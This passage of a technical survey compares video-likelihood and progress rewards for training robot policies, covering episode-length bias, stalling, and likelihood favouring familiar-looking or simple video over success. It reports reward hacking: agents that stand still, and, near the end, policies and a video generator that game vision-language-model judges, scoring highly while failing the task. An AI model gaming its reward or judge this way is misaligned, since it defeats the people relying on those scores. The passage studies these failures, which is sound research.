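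Fixed-length episodes hide this bias. If every attempt lasts 100 steps, adding 10 to the reward at each step adds 1,000 to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. DeepMind Control tasks normally run for a fixed number of steps, so VIPER's good results there are little evidence of what it would do if a robot could end an episode by falling or breaking something. A fixed length doesn't prevent stalling, though, since the idle arm in the earlier example scored more over the same 50 steps.

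When episodes vary in length, the bias can also make a poor reward look good. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with an environment where the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always ends episodes early does well in the −1 version without learning anything about the task. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that a reward with a suitable sign can give good results without any expert demonstrations.

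One remedy is a reward that can be positive or negative, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator easily recognizes an untrained agent, so such a reward is mostly negative at first and the agent may learn to end the episode early. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that this risk is greatest when an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task.

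Kostrikov and colleagues instead treat the end of an episode as a separate state and have the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the experts' episodes end when the drawer shuts, an agent gets a high reward for ending the episode that way and a low one for ending it by breaking the drawer.

Rewarding the change in progress gives the agent little reason to stall or end the episode early, because waiting earns nothing and ending early gives up progress it could still make. But if the reward at each step is the progress estimate itself, the agent has a strong reason to delay finishing. For example, an agent closing a drawer earns 95 by leaving it 95% shut for 100 steps, while the final push earns 1 and ends the episode.

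### Both kinds of reward on the same tasks

The DiTaR experiments offer the most direct comparison, because Li and colleagues trained VIPER and the progress reward ReWiND on expert videos of the same tasks. ReWiND had the higher average success rate on both benchmarks, MetaWorld and ManiSkill. With either reward, however, agents finished with at least 80% success on four of the 12 MetaWorld tasks, compared with six for the success signal alone. On ManiSkill, VIPER reached that level on one of the four tasks, ReWiND on none, and the success signal alone on two. ReWiND's higher average thus came from partial success on more tasks, and adding a progress reward could also hurt performance.

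ReWiND's reward was not consistently more robust than VIPER's to changes in appearance. On MetaWorld videos, moving the camera changed ReWiND's reward by 59.5%, more than it changed VIPER's, while strong lighting changes altered it by 30.1%, less than they altered VIPER's. On the real-robot videos, moving the camera changed ReWiND's reward by 60.8%, about six times as much as it changed VIPER's.

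Locally shuffling the frames of MetaWorld videos lowered VIPER's average reward but left that of ReWiND, a progress model, almost unchanged (+0.1%). If each frame keeps roughly the same progress estimate when it is moved, shuffling reorders the estimates without much changing their average.

Kim and colleagues compared VIPER with Rank2Reward, which learns to predict which of two frames comes later and combines that prediction with a discriminator. They used the EPIC distance to measure how far each learned reward was from a reference reward. EPIC ignores differences in scale and shaping that wouldn't change the best policy. A distance of 0 means two rewards are equivalent, and 0.71 means they are uncorrelated.

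| Task | VIPER | Rank2Reward | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Pushing an object | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attaching a furniture leg | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Rank2Reward was closer to the reference than VIPER on three tasks and further from it on two, so learning the order of frames gave no consistent advantage. The largest difference was on the furniture task, where the robot picks up a leg, inserts it and screws it in. VIPER's reward was almost unrelated to which subtask the robot had reached. REDS did far better, but the reference for this task was the same kind of subtask label that REDS trains on.

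A real robot then practiced the furniture task for 150 episodes. The average number of completed subtasks rose from 1.10 to 1.25 with VIPER and to 2.45 with REDS. Part of REDS's advantage may come from its data, which included subtask labels and 200 additional attempts by a trained policy.

TimeRewarder shows how well a progress reward can work, although Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with a generative model. On ten MetaWorld tasks with 100 expert videos each, agents that received its reward and a success signal learned best on nine. They also outperformed agents trained with MetaWorld's hand-written dense reward on nine of the ten tasks. Without the success signal, the agents learned to complete parts of the tasks but never succeeded within the 200,000 training steps. The training was short, but this dependence on a success signal resembles Diffusion Reward's.

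Progress models can also give high rewards to familiar motion that doesn't accomplish the task. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a robot imitates the motion of opening a window without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward scored this as progress, while TimeRewarder's estimate increased only when the robot made useful contact. One selected example doesn't show how often this happens, but *RARM* (2026) also warns that existing progress rewards can give high scores to scenes that look plausible but are physically wrong.

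### ViVa: a video generator that predicts progress

A model's original purpose doesn't determine which kind of reward it provides. *ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes Wan2.2, the video generator used in Uni-Mo, and trains it to predict a value, which estimates how the rest of an attempt will go.

ViVa keeps Wan2.2's architecture but changes what its compressed frames contain. The model receives images from three cameras and a frame that encodes the robot's joint state and similar body measurements. It then denoises two more frames, one for the robot's body state 50 steps later and one for the value. ViVa turns the value into a frame by copying the number into every cell. After a single denoising step, it averages the cells to get a number back.

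The training target at step $t$ of an attempt that lasts $T$ steps is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{T - t}{T} & \text{if the attempt succeeds,} \\[2mm] \dfrac{T - t}{T} + 1 & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

Halfway through an attempt, the target is 0.5 for a success and 1.5 for a failure. Lower is better in this formula, but in the paper's tests an increase counts as good, so the sign presumably changes before evaluation. The target depends on elapsed time and the final outcome, not on how likely the frames are. A smooth, familiar-looking attempt that fails therefore gets a bad label, whereas a likelihood reward would have no information about the failure.

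ViVa guides a robot's training indirectly, by supplying values to a training method called RECAP. RECAP uses them to estimate which recorded actions turned out better than expected and trains the policy accordingly. The robot then collects new attempts for another round. Lv and colleagues ran two rounds on folding a shirt, packing a box and tidying a paper roll. Average success was 80.0% with ViVa and 63.3% with a value model built on a vision-language model. Both versions started from a policy trained only by imitation learning, which succeeded 40.0% of the time.

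The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials per task. If so, the two value models differ by only five successes in 30 trials. ViVa was also faster, taking 0.18 seconds per frame compared with 0.32. At that speed, scoring 10 million steps would take three weeks on one machine, but RECAP only scores recorded attempts.

To find out what the video generator contributed, Lv and colleagues marked milestones and errors in 50 held-out episodes per task. A model detected a milestone if its value increased afterward, and an error if its value decreased. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentages detected for the shirt, the box and the paper roll, in that order:

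| Value model | Milestones detected | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 40.7 / 76.5 / 70.4 | 50.0 / 50.6 / 66.7 |
| Video generator with images only | 100 / 85.3 / 65.1 | 50.0 / 44.9 / 44.4 |
| Video generator with images and body state | 99.8 / 77.8 / 64.4 | 100 / 52.7 / 44.4 |
| Full ViVa, which also predicts the future body state | 99.0 / 73.3 / 76.2 | 100 / 61.2 / 77.8 |
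| Full ViVa without video pretraining | 77.0 / 52.3 / 48.9 | 50.0 / 52.4 / 66.7 |

Video pretraining helped on every measure. Without it, milestone detection fell by 21 to 27 percentage points and was close to chance for the box and the paper roll. Error detection also fell, though the shirt results are hard to interpret. Every reported rate for the shirt is 0%, 50% or 100%, perhaps because the test included few errors.

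Pretraining doesn't explain all of ViVa's advantage over the vision-language model. Replacing that model with a video generator didn't improve error detection on any task until ViVa also received the robot's body state, which the vision-language model never had. Predicting the future body state helped further with the box and the paper roll. Predicting future images along with the value made the value less accurate, so the final version of ViVa doesn't generate video.

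## Does likelihood favor familiar-looking behavior over success?

A video model trained only on successful demonstrations learns what success looks like, but its data doesn't show which details made the demonstrations succeed. Suppose all fifty drawer films end with the drawer fully shut and a blue cup on the table. One agent leaves the drawer a centimeter open, and another shuts it fully after someone has removed the cup. Both produce frames unlike any in the films, so the likelihood reward should fall in both cases. It may well fall further for the missing cup, which changes more of the picture than the small gap does.

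Agents rewarded for video likelihood may learn behavior that looks like the demonstrations whether or not it completes the task. If the training videos showed many different cups, the model would assign higher likelihood to cups it wasn't trained on. But videos of successful attempts never show a gap, so the model can only extrapolate how improbable a gap is.

Bayes' rule shows how much a likelihood can contain about success. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the demonstrators produce video $x$ in any attempt, good or bad. For a perfect model of their successful attempts,

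$$\log p(x \mid \text{success}) = \log p(x) + \log p(\text{success} \mid x) - \log p(\text{success}).$$

If $x$ certainly fails, the second term on the right is minus infinity, so a perfect model would rule out every failure. A real model trained on fifty films can't separate failures from successes so sharply. When a video leaves the outcome in doubt, the probability of success has little effect on the likelihood. A video that is certain to succeed gains only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats over one with a 10% chance, while $\log p(x)$ can differ by hundreds of nats for reasons unrelated to the drawer.

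### Problems in the VIPER experiments

On RLBench, Escontrela et al. (2023) found that the video model gave high likelihoods to a motionless arm, and the resulting agents rarely moved or touched anything. They suspect this was partly due to the simulator's high control frequency and the slow start of the demonstrated movements. Consecutive frames were often nearly identical, so "no change" was a good prediction even though no demonstration consisted only of standing still. They then used only every fourth frame to train the model and compute rewards.

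Another variant had a similar fault. Its reward was the negative of the prediction error of BYOL, a network that predicts its own encodings of future frames. BYOL outputs a single prediction instead of a distribution, and it was inaccurate more than a few steps ahead. Agents often ended up holding a stationary pose, which earned a high reward.

In demonstrations of the Atari game Pong, the expert never let the opponent score, so the opponent's score was always zero. During training, the agent tended to play more erratically as soon as the opponent won a point. The unfamiliar digit stayed on the screen and made the reward noisier, though it was irrelevant to hitting the ball. Masking the scoreboard generally made play more stable.

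Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, had the opposite problem. When the token grid was too small, the video model failed to represent the ball. A ball covers only a few pixels, so an encoder can omit it and still reconstruct nearly the whole picture. The reward then doesn't depend on whether the paddle returns the ball or misses it, at least until something else on the screen changes. A larger grid can preserve the ball, but it uses more tokens per frame, so fewer frames fit in the context.

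Escontrela and colleagues mention most of these problems only briefly and show learning curves only for Pong, so it is unknown how often the problems occur. An irrelevant digit disturbed the reward, which could also fail to reflect the object that decides the game. The warning that agents in random environments may prefer whatever is easiest to predict also suggests that likelihood can favor predictable behavior over success.

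### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Research on image models had already found that a high likelihood doesn't mean an image resembles the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers took an average of 2.39 bits per pixel value, compared with 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the house numbers' average log-likelihood was about 2,300 nats higher.

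Two other types of model made the same error, including one that was autoregressive, like VIPER's transformer. Glow trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of assigning higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to pixel values varying less in the house-number images. In a simplified model of this effect, each of the 3,072 values follows its own bell curve. An image with every value at its average would be a featureless blur, but it would score half a nat per value more than a typical image, or 1,536 nats in total.

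Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that the problem arises because complexity affects likelihood too much, since simple images are easy to predict. Diffusion models are also sensitive to complexity. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood bound that come from low noise levels.

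In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the search began, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, these images were more likely than all 512 ordinary samples in each comparison. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, those that contained less information, as measured by compressed file size, tended to have higher likelihood, with a correlation of 97%. The set included heavily blurred copies, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be among ordinary photographs.

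Ordinary sampling almost never produces such images, just as a weighted coin almost never lands heads 1,000 times in a row. But an agent with a likelihood reward searches for whatever scores highest, as Karczewski and colleagues did, rather than sampling from the model.

### Which of these findings apply to video prediction?

A video model that predicts each frame from earlier ones can reuse what it has already seen. A cluttered background lowers the likelihood of later frames only slightly, so a plain table has less of an advantage over a messy one. Change still lowers the likelihood, and the simplest video is one in which nothing happens. The image results therefore fit the motionless arms in VIPER's early experiments. Later work on video generators has met the same problem. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2's predictions as part of a reward for a video model and notes that this part tends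 to favor static but high-quality video.

An agent also has less freedom than a search through all possible images. It can't draw cartoons or blur the camera, though it can move out of view or stand still. VIPER's likelihood reward also can't rise above zero, while the densities that Glow and diffusion models assign have no upper limit.

Unfamiliar details can still degrade the reward when the model conditions on earlier frames. In Pong, the reward became noisier after the opponent scored, although the new digit was then in the context and a model could have predicted it by copying. In the Diffusion Reward experiments, Huang and colleagues found that even new expert videos received lower likelihoods than the training videos.

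The image experiments are weaker evidence about near misses. Pictures of house numbers differ from pictures of animals in almost every pixel, whereas a failed attempt to close a drawer may differ from a successful one in only a few pixels.

### The drawer and the lamp

A failure can score higher than a success without any extreme numbers. Suppose each clip has 50 frames of 64 tokens, or 3,200 tokens in all. In one clip, the arm stops early and leaves the drawer open, which changes 20 tokens. The model assigns each changed token a probability about 150 times lower than that of the token in the demonstrations. This lowers the log-likelihood by 5 nats per changed token, or 100 nats in total.

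In the other clip, the arm shuts the drawer, but a second lamp is on. The lamp lowers each token's log-probability by 0.1 nats, which cuts its probability by about 10%, and lowers the clip's total by 320 nats. The failed attempt therefore scores 220 nats more than the successful one. A drop of just over 3% in each token's probability would be enough to reverse the ranking. These figures are invented, but in MetaWorld tests by Li and colleagues, heavy lighting changes altered VIPER's reward by about half.

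The effect on an agent depends on whether it can influence the light. If the second lamp is on in a random half of the episodes, shutting the drawer still raises the reward by 100 nats on average, but the agent needs more episodes to detect the difference. With ten successes and ten failures, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 72 nats. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to 23.

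If the agent's own movements change the light, the reward can teach the wrong behavior. Suppose that whenever the arm reaches for the drawer, it casts a shadow over half the image for 35 frames, and that the demonstrations didn't show this shadow. At 0.1 nats per shaded token, the shadow lowers the total reward by 112 nats. If the agent loses less than that by leaving the drawer open, it gets a higher reward by staying away from the drawer.

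The example may even overstate how much failure lowers the reward. Once the arm has been still long enough, the model's context contains only frames of a motionless arm and an open drawer, and the most probable next frame is another like them. The failure may therefore lower the reward when the arm stops but not afterward, as with the stalled agent in the previous section.

### When familiar behavior is successful behavior

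Likelihood reflected success in the original VIPER experiments. In 2023, Escontrela and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between VIPER's average reward and the task return over 40 recorded episodes. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with XIPER, using 100 episodes of a two-legged running task. The likelihood reward correlated closely with the true reward, both step by step and over whole episodes.

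The XIPER test mixed expert episodes with random movement, which are easy to tell apart. A reward that only detected a running posture would also have done well. The overall correlation would still be high even if likelihood were unrelated to success among episodes that all look competent.

Trained agents provide better evidence, because training reinforces any behavior that earns reward, even if it doesn't accomplish the task. VIPER's agents still came close to expert performance on the control tasks, and XIPER's agents did well on most of theirs. Yang and colleagues found that removing the exploration bonus improved performance on some tasks but severely reduced it on the running task. So the likelihood reward sometimes works well on its own.

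In most control tasks, looking right is nearly the same as succeeding. A simulated body can hardly produce 16 frames of convincing running without running. But in an assembly task, a robot can make the right movements and still fail because the part is slightly out of place. DIFO's frozen variant failed at most of its tasks, which suggests that VIPER's good results don't extend to every frozen model.

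The choice of demonstrations, such as the best 5% of episodes for VIPER's control tasks, also gives the model information about success. If many of the rejected episodes fail because of a weak grip on a handle, weak grips will be rare in the training videos and the model will give them a low probability. When Escontrela and colleagues mapped the likelihoods of an Atari episode with random play, the low values appeared around the ball, which shows that the model could respond to a small but decisive detail.

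Fifty videos are too few for the absence of a rarer event to be informative. A harmless variation that appears in 2% of successful attempts has a 36% chance of appearing in none of the fifty, in which case the model cannot distinguish it from a rare mistake.

### Tests on near misses

Near misses are a stricter test than random movement because the robot does almost everything right. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a real robot that reaches for a microwave door and misses the handle. VIP, the progress reward based on distance to a goal image, gave the episode some positive reward. A reward based on predicted motion gave none, because the microwave never moved. This is a single episode, but policies trained with the motion-based reward also outperformed those trained with VIP on all three hardware tasks.

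In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a gripper that closes slightly to one side of an object and then lifts. The movement resembles a good grasp, but the object stays on the table. They tested how well several signals from a world model, which predicts the results of a robot's actions, separate failures from successes. Prediction error and similarity to a goal had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.50, no better than chance. A distance measure they trained on matched pairs of successes and failures reached 0.85.

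The world model predicts abstract features and receives the robot's actions, so its error differs from VIPER's likelihood. But the result agrees with the Dream2Reward comparison described earlier, where denoising error ranked failures above successes more than half the time. Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the predicted features, using outcome labels. It separated successful from failed episodes with an AUC of 0.81 even before they added the matched pairs. The features contained information about the outcome, but the simpler signals didn't isolate it from everything else that varied. The drawer example is similar, since 20 of its 3,200 tokens are informative.

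Video models can also fail to predict that a near miss will fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful robot demonstrations and changed the actions partway through, for example by releasing the object early or tilting the wrist, then ran each altered version to see whether it failed. Even after further training on the standard data, Cosmos Policy, a video model that also estimates a value for the outcome, gave 80% of 484 verified failures a value above 0.5. Its AUC was 0.495, about chance. In 27 of 30 failures on a real robot arm, another video model's predictions looked more like the successful outcome than the failed one.

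This optimism is less of a problem for a likelihood reward than for some alternatives. If the model predicts that the object will rise with the gripper but the object stays on the table, the actual frame is improbable and the reward drops. A conditional-entropy reward does not depend on that frame, so it could stay high. However, the drop in likelihood comes only from the few tokens that show the object, and it may end once the empty gripper is in the context.

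None of these experiments trains an agent on a likelihood reward and counts its near misses. A first step could be to test whether a video model's likelihood separates successful robot attempts from failed ones, using the recordings in *FailBench* (2026). This benchmark, which tests vision-language models as judges of success, combines robot attempts from several existing datasets and includes the robot's instruction and a success or failure label for each. Failures make up 54% of the attempts.

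### How well do the remedies work?

The table lists five changes to the drawer example. A success in changed light scores higher than a failure in normal light only if the open drawer lowers the likelihood more than the change in light does.

| Reward | Cost of the lamp | Cost of the open drawer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original likelihood | 320 | 100 | Failure |
| Every fourth frame | 80 | 25 | Failure |
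| Mask that leaves 10 tokens per frame | 50 | 100 | Success |
| Minus a background model equally sensitive to light | 0 | 80 | Success |
| Minus a background model trained in varied light | 256 | 80 | Failure |
| Likelihood plus 250 for success | 320 | 350 | Success |

**Frame spacing** can reduce the reward for standing still. In RLBench, each of VIPER's tokens is about four pixels wide. Suppose an arm moves one pixel per frame, so its tokens change in one frame out of four, and the model can't predict which one. Standing still then has a probability of 0.75 at each step. If the model uses every fourth frame instead, the tokens change at almost every step, and standing still becomes improbable. Wider spacing doesn't help if the experts paused, and it also reduces the penalties for the lamp and the open drawer by about the same factor.

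*PAVXploreRL* penalizes generated videos that resemble what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a robot that takes no action. A similar penalty for an agent would discourage stalling, but it would also penalize an arm that rests after shutting a drawer.

**Masking** works when a developer knows which parts of the image don't matter. It improved results on Pong, where the scoreboard has a fixed position. In the drawer example, with a mask around the drawer, the lamp can affect only 500 tokens. But a mask can remove useful information. Pong's scoreboard shows who is winning, although the experts' one-sided games had made it useless to the model.

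**A background model** has the strongest theoretical support. If it learns $p(x)$ from all the demonstrators' attempts, subtracting its log-likelihood from that of the success model leaves $\log p(\text{success} \mid x)$ plus a constant, by the equation at the start of this section. Research on detecting unfamiliar images uses the same idea. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) cites earlier work showing that autoregressive models detect these images better when the score accounts for background statistics. Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity with an ordinary file compressor. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the compressor acts as a general-purpose model that also gives simple images a high probability, so the correction cancels their unfair advantage.

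The cancellation works only if irrelevant changes affect both models' log-likelihoods equally. In the table, the lamp lowers the first background model's log-likelihood by 0.1 nats per token, the same as for the success model, and the open drawer lowers it by 1 nat per token. The second background model was trained in varied light, so the lamp lowers its log-likelihood by only 0.02 nats per token and most of the lamp's effect doesn't cancel. A background model trained on random movement is also limited because it helps to separate skilled behavior from random behavior, which a likelihood reward already does fairly well, while the hard case is a skilled attempt that fails.

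Another possible correction is to reward typical likelihoods instead of high ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether images get about the same likelihood as the training data usually does. With a Glow model trained on faces, however, CIFAR images passed the test at least as easily as new faces. Similarly, a robot that left the drawer open could pass if that lowered its log-likelihood by 100 nats and moving less than the experts raised it by the same amount.

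Training on near misses supplies information that successful videos lack, but the choice of failures matters. Xu and colleagues found that training on their altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures, while training on an equal number of failures from a policy's own attempts produced a gap of 0.014. In their main test, the method reduced the share of failures rated above 0.5 from 80% to 30% and raised the AUC to 0.743, but it also increased the share of successes rated as failures from 31% to 38%.

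Xu and colleagues warn that a model can seem less optimistic because it gives everything a low value. On one set of longer tasks, only 2.5% of failures got a value above 0.5, but the model also classified 99.4% of successes as failures. To use failures, a likelihood reward would also need separate labels, as in DIFO, or a second model.

**Adding a success reward** corrects the ranking directly, but only if the reward is large enough. In the drawer example, the reward must exceed 220 nats, so the usual reward of 1 would have almost no effect unless the developer rescaled the likelihood.

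DiTaR clearly outperformed VIPER and Diffusion Reward, but it still relies on the environment's success signal, and Li and colleagues leave learning from video alone to future work. Diffusion Reward also did much worse on harder tasks without a success signal. These results suggest that, in manipulation, generative rewards mainly help an agent find its first successes, while another signal defines what counts as success. VIPER's control tasks show that the extra signal isn't always necessary. The problem isn't unique to likelihood, because TimeRewarder's agents also failed to complete their tasks without a success signal.

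Outside a simulator, someone or something has to supply that signal. ViVa, for example, needs a success or failure label for every attempt that Lv and colleagues recorded. Vision-language models could reduce the labeling work. *TOPReward* distinguished 150 successful robot attempts from 129 failed ones with an AUC of 0.965, without training on success labels. GPT-5-mini did worse in a test described in *Robometer* (2026), where it recognized every success but missed most failures.

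A judge that works on recordings may also fail once an agent learns to maximize its scores. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), many policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini models as the reward earned high progress scores while their actual success rates stayed near zero. *Wan-R1* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge generated videos of maze solutions, and the generator learned to show confident-looking movement along plausible but wrong paths. Training became stable with a reward that checks the path against the correct solution and gives credit for partial progress. A sensor on the drawer would allow a similar check, but folding a shirt or tidying a table is much harder to verify.
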